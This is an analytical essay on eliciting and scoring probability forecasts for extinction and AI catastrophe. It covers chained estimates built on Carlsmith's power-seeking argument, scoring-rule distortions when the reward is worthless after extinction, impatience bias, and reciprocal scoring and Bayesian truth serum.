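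*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of probability, argues that the choice of reference class isn't really a problem, because forecasters can choose whichever method promises good calibration on the kind of events they care about. That is sound advice for insurers but doesn't help with extinction, where there is no set of events on which to check a method. A designer who wants to supply starting points should therefore offer several, explain where each comes from and ask forecasters which one they used. Offering just one could anchor forecasters, as lists of everyday risks can.

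### Breaking the event into steps

A forecaster can instead divide a catastrophe into steps that all have to happen, and multiply their probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes for a two-step version, the rule applies even when the steps are not independent. Each probability must be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

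In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues through a chain of this kind. The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Later premises are that some of those systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, and that this will go so far that humanity permanently loses control. The final premise is that this loss would be an existential catastrophe.

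People can use a chain like this to see where they disagree and to apply evidence that bears on only one step. For example, to judge whether people would stop AI systems that were seizing power, Carlsmith considers how societies have reacted to other dangerous technologies. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, and fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. Those facts would be hard to apply to the single question "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims and reviews the evidence for some of them.

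Forecasters make mistakes when they judge each step on its own. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect the steps to be linked. Rapid progress leaves less time to learn from early failures, and fierce competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, so the same conditions make several steps more likely at once. The following chain is loosely based on his, but all the numbers are invented. In this example, the forecaster thinks a dangerous future, with rapid progress and fierce competition, is just as likely as a calm one.

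| Step | Dangerous future | Calm future | Average of the two | Given all earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI systems capable of taking power | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| They deploy some that have unintended goals | 80% | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| Some of those systems seek power | 80% | 20% | 50% | 76% |
| People fail to stop them and lose control for good | 80% | 20% | 50% | 79% |
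| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Product** | **37%** | **0.14%** | **5.6%** | **18.5%** |

If the forecaster treats the steps as independent and multiplies their average probabilities, the result is 5.6%. But the forecaster's own beliefs imply 18.5%, halfway between 37% and 0.14%. The two figures differ because each step that happens makes the dangerous future more likely. After the first two steps, the chance of being in that future has risen from 50% to 94%, so the later steps should get higher probabilities than they would on their own.

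Breaking an event into too many successive steps can also lower a forecaster's answer, whereas listing alternative causes tends to raise it. Suppose a chain has ten steps, each 99% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The event is then about 90% likely. A forecaster who is reluctant to sound so certain, and writes 90% for each step, will end up with about 35%.

A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could permanently lose meaningful control through gradual institutional change, without a sudden catastrophe. To get the total probability, a forecaster has to add the probability of the other routes. Asking for the total first helps here, as it does with lists of causes.

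Bates criticises chained estimates for a different reason in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a prize competition on AI forecasts. He argues that when the probability of each step is uncertain by orders of magnitude, a few very high possibilities can dominate the average. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the invented chain, too, the average of 18.5% is far from the risk in either future. Showing the whole spread is useful, especially if research could reveal which future is coming. But someone who has to act before finding out, and who thinks the two futures equally likely, faces an 18.5% chance of catastrophe. For that person, the lower, more typical figure would be the wrong one to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

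### When a tiny estimate depends on one argument

Sometimes an expert does have a calculation, and it gives a reassuringly small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn against using that number directly. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the expert's argument is sound, the calculation only gives P(X | A). The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

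Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the report contains a serious error, and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability of a catastrophe with the report in error is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The total probability is just over that, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so refining the report's calculation would hardly change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist's spoken remark that put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10^40. With the same two error figures, the total would still be 1 in a million.

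An error rate of 0.1% is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They suggest assessing the background theory, the model built from it and the arithmetic separately. Arithmetic alone can introduce serious errors. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

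An error could also mean the true risk is lower, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can fall by almost nothing. The same reasoning lowers a forecast that doom is 99.9999% certain. It makes little difference to moderate forecasts, such as the 6% that the XPT's experts gave for extinction.

A second argument can lower the floor that the chance of error puts under an estimate. If it reaches the same figure and has its own independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both arguments fail is 1 in a million, and the total probability falls to about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues say that P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is wrong, is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of error. For natural hazards, forecasters can fall back on humanity's survival record, which makes a risk much above 1 in 87,000 a year unlikely however badly the experts have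 miscalculated. For new technologies there is no such record, so forecasters have to guess.

### Why loss of value is harder still

None of these starting points works well for loss of value. Forecasters know that humanity has survived, but not how much of its potential it has already lost. Historical records also can't establish that a loss is permanent. They include many tyrannies, but nobody could confirm that one was permanent while there was still time for it to fall.

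It is also unclear which events a forecaster would count as existential catastrophes. Carlsmith discusses this problem in a note on Ord's definition of the term. If humanity's potential includes every future that people could choose, however unlikely, then a totalitarian regime doesn't destroy that potential, because its rulers could always decide to build a wonderful world. If potential means the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers had thought can count as a catastrophe. Two forecasters with different definitions would disagree even about which past events came close.

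This is another reason to ask whether a specific outcome will occur and ask separately how bad it would be. For example, if the question is whether one regime will control every country for a thousand years, forecasters can at least use the history of empires and dictatorships as a rough guide.

### Whether to state a probability at all

Some people conclude that nobody should put a number on events like these. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky distinguished single events that either happen or don't, such as a nuclear war next year, from rare events with many similar cases, such as a rare word coming next in a sentence. He considers the first kind impossible to predict. But there are so many words and sentences that mathematicians can prove results about words they have not yet seen. His group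 used such methods to predict terrorist incidents across some 12,000 cities, and the predictions tracked the actual numbers well.

Narayanan and Kapoor object more narrowly, to governments using forecasts of AI risk to justify restricting people's freedom. They largely agree with Scott Alexander, who defends giving probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, and they don't object to forecasts of AI risk as an academic exercise or a guide to private decisions. But they think a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom. It could justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory, but they find neither for extinction from AI. Without those, they say, a forecast is just a guess, and writing it as a percentage makes it seem more authoritative than it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper,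 partly confirms the lack of theory. It reports that scenarios of AI catastrophe have become more sophisticated but that there are few methods for giving them probabilities.

The main reply, which Karger and Tetlock also make, is that a forecaster who refuses to state a number is still making a judgement. Hickman notes in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. Words such as "unlikely" also mean different things to different people. With numbers, others can see when a forecaster changes her mind. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023, and by 11 February they had raised it to 70%, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This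 example supports using numbers for political events that resolve soon, but it doesn't support the claim that anyone can do the same for extinction.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the more basic point that decision-makers often can't wait for better evidence. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers who feared a disaster had too few past launches to calculate the risk, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Decisions about AI are similar, since doing nothing is also a choice.

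Both sides have a point, but they are mostly answering different questions. Decision-makers may be unable to avoid rough judgements of probability, but a government need not treat a median estimate of 3% like an insurer's accident rate. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the danger is negligible. One of their readers replied that such policies should also hold up if the danger is high, which seems fair if the estimates are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

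An elicitation can include people who reject exact figures by asking whether they think a risk is high enough to justify some costly precaution. Orlitsky described a debate between the computer scientists Martin Hellman and Vinton Cerf, who could not agree on whether nuclear war in the next year even has a probability but did agree that the risk was too high.

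## Settling and scoring the question when payment may never matter

The designer should also decide in advance who will rule on the question and on what evidence, because forecasters who expect different rulings are in effect answering different questions.

### Who rules, and on what evidence

A population threshold is the easiest criterion to judge. Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* uses the XPT's threshold for extinction, and anyone living in a populated city in 2100 will know that the answer is no. The word "cause" leaves some room for argument. According to Longterm Wiki, Metaculus refers ambiguous or disputed rulings to a council.

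Even head counts need careful definitions. Another Metaculus question is whether the population will *decrease* by at least 10% within five years, while the XPT asked whether 10% of people would *die*. Births add about 8% to the world's population every five years. If births continued at that rate, the population would fall by 10% only if about 18% of people died. A disaster in which 12% died would count in the XPT but not on Metaculus.

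Some questions can resolve partway between no and yes. The XPT, for example, planned to count a suspected laboratory leak as a fraction of an event. The Brier score still rewards honest answers in such cases, but the best answer is the expected fraction. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to a full yes and a 20% chance to a ruling of 0.5 should answer 20%, which readers can't distinguish from a 20% chance of a clear-cut event.

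A question about whether humanity has permanently lost most of its future value may be impossible to settle. It can resolve to no if humanity recovers, but never to yes, because no one can confirm that the loss is permanent. The judges may also be unreliable, since a panel appointed by a world dictatorship would presumably report that things had turned out well. Asking about a specific outcome, such as one regime ruling every country for a set period, helps only if that period can end before the question's deadline.

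### Leaving the ruling to a future panel

When there is nothing simple to count, a designer can ask forecasters how a group of experts will rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question of this kind about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as an AI system on sale that meets two conditions:

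- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming the panel agrees before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

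A panel makes sense here because nobody is likely to test a system against every office job in the economy. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, and the question runs for 74 years. A forecaster has to guess who will be on the panel in 2090 and whether anyone will still be polling it. Panelists could also disagree about what they are voting on, because a footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition, under which AI must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

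Forecasters also have to allow for the panel's mistakes. Let s be the chance that the panel recognises the event if it has happened, and f the chance that it wrongly declares the event if it hasn't. Then

P(panel says yes) = P(X) × s + (1 − P(X)) × f

For a likely event, predicting the panel's ruling instead of the event itself makes little difference. Suppose the panel has a 95% chance of ruling yes if the event has happened (s) and a 5% chance of ruling yes if it hasn't (f). Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance should then answer 77%. The difference is larger if the event is a loss of most future value, which the forecaster thinks has a 3% chance, and the panel is less reliable, with s = 60% and f = 10%. The forecaster should then answer 11.5%, of which 9.7 percentage points come from false alarms. A reader who took the 11.5% for the forecaster's own view would overstate it almost fourfold.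 The designer can avoid this by asking for both the forecaster's own probability and a prediction of the panel's ruling.

Survivors could judge how high the risk of extinction had been, although no panel could confirm extinction itself. The play-money market question *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?* relies on such a judgment. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, AI professionals, superintelligences and others in 2100 on what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. When a reader asked what would happen if the creator was dead by then, the creator replied that whoever ran the market should conduct the poll as faithfully as possible. Traders have put the answer at 38%.

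Since only survivors can vote, though, their verdict will tend to be too reassuring. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard to control, with a 40% risk of extinction, or easy to control, with a 2% risk. She puts the overall risk at 21%. But humanity is more likely to survive if AI is easy to control, and the survivors will probably have found out which it was. If they name the risk that applied, she should expect their answer to average about 16%.

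The related question *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign to our survival* tries to correct for this. Future experts state their estimate as a Beta distribution, in which α stands for the evidence for survival and β for the evidence against, so the chance of survival is α / (α + β). The question then subtracts one from α, because the experts have seen humanity survive once more than today's forecasters have. This works if the experts have learned only that humanity survived, but it cannot remove what they have learned about how dangerous AI turned out to be.

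### When the reward is worth less if the event happens

Suppose now that somebody trustworthy will rule and pay. A forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. If the event happens, her score matters to her only w times as much as it would otherwise, perhaps because money is of little use after a disaster. Her expected Brier loss is

wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the report that minimises it:

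r = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

She does best to report her true odds multiplied by w. For example, if p = 5% and w = 0.2, she should report a probability of about 1%.

| Weight w if the event happens | Best report if she believes 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 20.8% | 55.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every proper scoring rule, including the logarithmic score, gives the same formula, because the weight makes her act as if her belief were r, and a proper rule then rewards her for reporting r. A designer who knew w could calculate her belief from her report. But for extinction w is zero, so everyone's best report is zero and the designer can't recover their beliefs from it.

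The payment problem is much smaller for mass death than for extinction. If a disaster kills a tenth of humanity, a typical forecaster has about a 90% chance of surviving to collect. With w = 0.9, a forecaster who believes the probability is 9% would report about 8%.

A reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking Metaculus comment that recommends giving extinction by 2100 the lowest possible probability, because forecasters' scores won't matter if humanity goes extinct. The reader suspects that some forecasters take such comments seriously.

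The published forecasts don't show how many forecasters are pursuing points rather than reporting what they believe. The forecast for *Human extinction by 2100*, which the user jzima posted on Metaculus in November 2017, was 1% in October 2025, which could reflect either motive. On the question about AI and the 5,000 threshold, the median of 44 forecasters was also 1% in January 2025, but the mean was 19.1%. Some of them must have given very high answers, so they cannot all have been pursuing points.

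### How little accuracy pays

Even if the reward kept its full value, an ordinary score would give forecasters very little reason to think hard about small probabilities. Somebody who believes 1% and reports 0.1% increases her expected Brier loss by

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

If the organisers pay $100 for each point on the Brier scale, this tenfold understatement costs her less than one cent. If they pay in 2100 and she discounts the future at 5% a year, it costs her about 0.02 cents today. They would have to pay about $4.6 million per point for the mistake to cost her $10 in today's money.

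A forecasting website might also close before it has to pay. If it has a 2% chance of closing each year, it has only about a 22% chance of lasting until 2100, which reduces the expected cost of the mistake to about 0.005 cents. Something else must have motivated most of the work participants put into the XPT.

The logarithmic score punishes the same understatement more heavily. The expected loss is

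0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014

or $1.41 at $100 per point. A point doesn't mean the same thing on the two scales, so it is fairer to compare this mistake with a mistake about an even chance. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 0.1% instead of 1% costs about as much as reporting 58% instead of 50%. Under the Brier score, it costs only as much as reporting 50.9%.

This makes the logarithmic score better for rare events that people will survive. It doesn't help with extinction, because the extra penalty applies only if the event happens. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 1% loses about 90 cents more than one who said 0.1%.

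### When impatience raises a forecast

A forecaster's impatience can produce a weight above 1, which pushes reports up. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, distinguish events with a scheduled outcome, such as an election, from those that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as the outbreak of a war. Forecasters who predicted a war can be rewarded as soon as it starts, but those who doubted it have to wait until the deadline.

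Their example is a best-of-three match in which Alice leads Bob 1–0. Alice can win the match in the second game or the third, but Bob can win it only in the third. If the players are equally good, Alice has a 75% chance of winning the match, 50% in the second game and 25% in the third. Suppose a forecaster values a reward after the second game 20% more than one after the third. Two thirds of Alice's chance of winning comes from the second game, so on average the score counts 1.13 times as much if she wins as it does if Bob wins. Putting w = 1.13 into the formula gives a best report of 77%.

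The same thing happens when forecasters predict *when* an event will occur. Let F(t) be the probability that a forecaster really gives to the event happening by time t, T the time when it happens and d the rate at which she discounts the future. Hoga and Lehmann prove that, under a standard score for such forecasts, her best report is

G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−dT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−dT)]

where E stands for an average over the times she considers possible. G(t) is never lower than F(t). If she thinks an event is certain within ten years and equally likely at any moment, and discounts at 10% a year, she should give a 62% chance to the first five years instead of 50%. A forecaster with no patience at all should put everything on the earliest possible date.

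To see whether real forecasters behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann collected 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus in August 2024 and sorted them by hand. They compared 775 questions with fixed dates, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election, with 798 about events that could happen early, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. They excluded questions whose outcomes might not have been known by August 2024, because those that had already resolved would disproportionately be ones where the event happened early. Each of the 202 forecasters in the study had made at least 80 predictions of each type, across at least 40 questions of that type.

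Events forecast at 25% happened 23.2% of the time if their date was fixed, but only 17.1% of the time if they could happen early. The gap was larger at higher probabilities. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if they could happen early.

The two sets of questions had different mixes of topics, with more elections among those with fixed dates and more geopolitics and technology among the rest. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics, and compared each forecaster's answers across the two types of question. The gap barely changed. They calculate that removing the extra bias would have improved accuracy on events that could happen early by more than 3.5%.

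This is good evidence that people overestimate events with an open date, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason. Under the formula, impatience would explain the gap at 25% only if w were about 1.5. The median forecast had a horizon of only 118 days, and few people would value reputation points 50% more for getting them a few months sooner. Forecasters may instead overestimate how much will change.

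Hoga and Lehmann consider a mental bias of this sort unlikely, because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. That counts against a general habit of giving high numbers, but people who expect too much change would also give forecasts that are too low on such questions.

At least one forecaster has admitted to impatience. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) quote a comment by a forecaster in the top 1% on the platform CSET-Foretell about whether the US government would file an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster would gain a lot of points if the answer was yes, but a no would probably take five years, and the forecaster expected not to care by then.

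### Opposite errors for mass death and extinction

Impatience can raise a forecaster's reported probability of mass death, while the worthlessness of a reward after extinction can lower her reported probability of extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the XPT superforecasters' medians, 9% for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 1% for extinction. A website will score her as soon as a disaster happens, or in 2100 if none does, and she expects any disaster to come around 2060. At a discount rate of 5%, a reward in 2060 is worth seven times as much to her as one in 2100. Allowing for a 10% chance that she dies in the disaster, w, the value to her of a reward if the disaster happens relative to one if it doesn't, is about 6.3, and her best report for mass death is 39%.

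Her best report for extinction is still zero. Readers who saw 39% and 0% would conclude that she expects terrible disasters but is certain humanity will survive them. She actually believes about one in nine such disasters would end in extinction.

Metaculus users gave a 33% chance to the population falling by 10% within five years, and 1% to extinction. The gap between those figures is wider than in the XPT, even though the Metaculus population question is worded more strictly, so one would expect a lower answer to it. Incentives may have contributed to the wider gap, but Metaculus and the XPT also differ in who answered and when, so we can't tell from these figures how much.

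Hoga and Lehmann consider several remedies for impatience. Organisers could increase rewards over time to offset the wait, but they would need to know each forecaster's discount rate. They could correct forecasts afterwards, but only if they knew how forecasters distort them. They could remove the rewards, but forecasters would still gain reputation from being right early. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and to reward everyone on that date whether or not it has. For mass death, a designer could ask about 2030, 2035 and 2040, with a separate reward for each date. This wouldn't change extinction forecasts, since w stays at zero on every date.

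### Faults in the scores that platforms use

A platform can also create the wrong weight by accident. Sempere and Lawsen found an example on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the life of the question and multiplied it by the share of that time she had a forecast in place. If the question closed early, the site counted her few days of forecasts as full participation.

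In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves to no after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, those two weeks make up only 2/52 of the score. The forecast therefore counts 26 times as much if the event happens (w = 26), and a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%.

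The site can fix this just by multiplying the score by the share of the *planned* period that has passed. Metaculus did so in 2021, although new users were often surprised to earn fewer points when a question resolved early.

Good Judgment Inc replied that it had known about the fault. It said it had raised the matter during the 2011 to 2015 tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but other participants had voted against correcting it. It added that its superforecasters' private platform uses a proper scoring rule.

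The scoring fault matters for interpreting the XPT because Good Judgment recruits some superforecasters from the best performers on the public site, but it is unlikely to explain their success. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that exploiting the score could give an advantage of 10% to 20%, while Good Judgment's reported lead over other teams in the original tournament was 35% to 72%.

Prizes for the top few places also encourage forecasters to distort their forecasts, because a forecaster who wants to win has to stand out. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest, and 17.3% of the time if she distorted two of her forecasts. The advantage of distorting a single forecast became much smaller once there were about ten questions. Organisers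 can reduce the advantage further by awarding prizes through a lottery that gives better forecasters more tickets.

Scores that compare forecasters with the crowd can discourage them from forecasting rare events. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen, she can beat the crowd by only a few thousandths of a point by forecasting 0%. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters usually beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so answering this question would make a good forecaster's average worse. If the site ranks people by that average, those best able to correct the crowd's small probabilities have a reason to skip such questions.

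### Whether forecasters need to be paid

These calculations describe somebody who cares only about the score, and most people aren't like that. Hoga and Lehmann expect forecasters to distort their answers less than the theory predicts, citing research showing that people strongly prefer to be honest and to be seen as honest. Most Metaculus forecasts also earn no money.

Honesty also costs forecasters little because the sums involved are small. At $100 per Brier point, a forecaster who believes extinction has a 1% chance and says so gives up about one cent compared with reporting zero, a loss almost anyone would accept. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% gives up $6.30. The incentive to underreport is therefore strongest for the people who are most worried, but it is still slight compared with the satisfaction of stating their real opinion on the end of the world.

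An honest forecaster may still be careless. She can write down 1% after five seconds' thought, and no later result will show that five hours would have led her to 0.1%. Relying on reputation instead of payment can also bias forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann point out that experts usually get more blame for a disaster they failed to predict than for a false alarm, which gives them a reason to overstate risks. In a group that regards talk of extinction as foolish, forecasters would instead have a reason to understate them.

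Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio of questions to manage the trade-off between rigor and relevance. For questions that people will live to see resolved, such as deaths from a pandemic by 2030, a designer can use the logarithmic score and pay for accuracy on a fixed date. For questions about extinction and permanent losses, it is more honest to pay forecasters for their time, tell them that the outcome will never affect their reward, and ask them to explain their answers in writing so that others can at least check the reasoning.

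## Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

Forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, so some designers score them against something that can be observed sooner. They can compare a forecast with what other capable people say, or watch for earlier events that would be more likely if a catastrophe were coming.

Before the XPT, Karger and colleagues proposed measuring forecasters' intersubjective accuracy, which is their skill at predicting what other forecasters will say, alongside their accuracy about the world. Besides predicting others' probabilities, forecasters could predict how other people will rate near-term questions, written explanations and possible precautions.

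### Predicting the other team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a procedure with three steps:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each person studies the question with her own team, then predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organisers pay her more the smaller the squared distance between her answer and that median.

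They can pay everyone within weeks, even if the question is about the year 2300.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce good forecasts. If people expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

Other answers can serve as Schelling points. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. If two of them give the same answer, whichever it is, the third gains nothing by giving a different one.

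The designers add assumptions under which a lazy answer can never win. Anna always works hard, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does. The prize is large enough to justify the effort, and everyone expects people who work hard to reach the same answer. The last assumption is the doubtful one for extinction, since the XPT's participants worked on the question for months and still disagreed widely.

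### Believing 6% and saying 2%

Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction by 2100 has a 6% chance but expects the other team's median to be 2%. If she is right about the other team, answering 6% gives her a squared error of

(0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016

and answering 2% gives her none. The prize is a reason to say 2%.

She may also care about telling the truth. In the designers' model, α is the weight she puts on being close to the truth and π is the weight of the prize. Her best answer is then

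f = (α × 6% + π × 2%) / (α + π)

which is 4% if the two matter equally to her and 2.4% if the prize matters nine times as much. The pull disappears in the model itself, because each forecaster there has one unbiased clue about the truth and no reason to think that other people's clues point elsewhere. She expects them to say roughly what she believes.

Karger and colleagues give a similar answer to the worry about real forecasters. They argue that betting on the other team being biased is a poor way to win the prize if that team has a strong record. A forecaster who estimates 6% but expects equally careful and well-informed people to estimate 2% should also wonder whether her own estimate is right. She can reasonably keep both numbers only if she thinks the others lack some of her information or reason less well.

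To deal with private information, the designers suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If a forecaster knows a fact and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This works for something like an untranslated article, but it may not work for an argument about AI, because the other team can find the argument, discuss it and reject it, which would leave that team's median unchanged.

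Strong records also count for less on extinction, since nobody has a record on that question. An AI researcher may respect the superforecasters' results on elections and still think that they misjudge her field. She would then have good reason to believe the probability is 6% while expecting the superforecasters to say 2%. Reciprocal scoring would reward her for reporting 2%, which would hide the disagreement the organisers most need to know about.

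A designer can reduce the damage by asking forecasters for both their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's, and paying only for the prediction. The forecaster's own estimate of 6% then stays on record. Although it is unpaid, the forecaster will have had to study the subject to predict what other careful people would say.

### Testing reciprocal scoring on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of winning $100. The first group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter, the second competed to be closest to the actual outcomes, and the third competed to be closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters.

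The table gives median errors, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Basis of the prize | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |

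People who had to match the superforecasters were as accurate in their middle estimates as people who had to match reality, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. When the researchers scored the whole range of each person's answers, the group matching the superforecasters did somewhat worse than the group matching reality (p = 0.03).

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the experiment differed slightly from the method the designers had proposed. Participants predicted a separate panel's forecasts instead of joining two groups that predicted each other, and they may have thought of the panel as a close stand-in for the truth. The organisers also scored the panel on real outcomes, so its members had an incentive to get the oil price right. With extinction, no one would have that incentive. The experiment is good evidence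 that people will work for a prize tied to someone else's careful forecast, but it can't show that two groups will stay near the truth if they predict only each other.

A second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how much each of 13 policies would reduce that number. The teams agreed strongly on the ranking of the policies, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, and a later study of 114 European regions also found limits on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later analyses found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that the order the teams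 considered was stricter than most real ones.

The teams' estimates of the death toll show that forecasters can all make the same error. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who predicted the real toll would have lost money because her estimate was far from her peers' estimates. The teams never communicated, but they read the same epidemiological models and news stories, which partly explains why they agreed.

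In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. If that held for extinction, somebody who believed 6% would report about 5%, not 2%. However, these forecasters had less reason to expect disagreement than people on opposite sides of the argument about AI.

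Cheating is another risk. Two friends on different teams could agree on a number and skip the research. The designers suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams and scoring people against randomly chosen members of other teams. These measures don't deal with forecasters who want to influence policy. Lehmann notes that such methods assume a respondent cares about the reward and not about how the recipient uses her answer. With a $100 prize, that assumption is hard to defend for someone who has spent her career on AI safety or who runs an AI company.

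Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and he does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. There are few tests, the results are mostly weak, and many of the methods are too complicated for respondents to follow. He reports one encouraging result for rare events, from Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. Scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts made their low-probability judgements more accurate than offering no incentive did, and about as accurate as using the Brier score did.

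### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different reward in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the other respondents will give each answer. For giving answer k, she earns

ln(x_k / y_k)

where x_k is the share of people who gave that answer and y_k is the average share that people predicted (a geometric mean). She gains if her answer is more common than people expected and loses if it is less common. A separate term rewards her for predicting the shares accurately.

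Suppose respondents are asked whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 3%. On average, they predict that 20% will say yes and 80% will say no, but 30% say yes and 70% say no. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41, and each person who said no scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13, even though most people said no.

The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Somebody who believes that the risk is above 3% will usually expect more people to share that view than somebody who disagrees would. She therefore thinks the average prediction will underestimate how many people give her answer, so she expects to score best by giving it. This is an advantage over reciprocal scoring, which pushes a forecaster with a minority view towards the majority.

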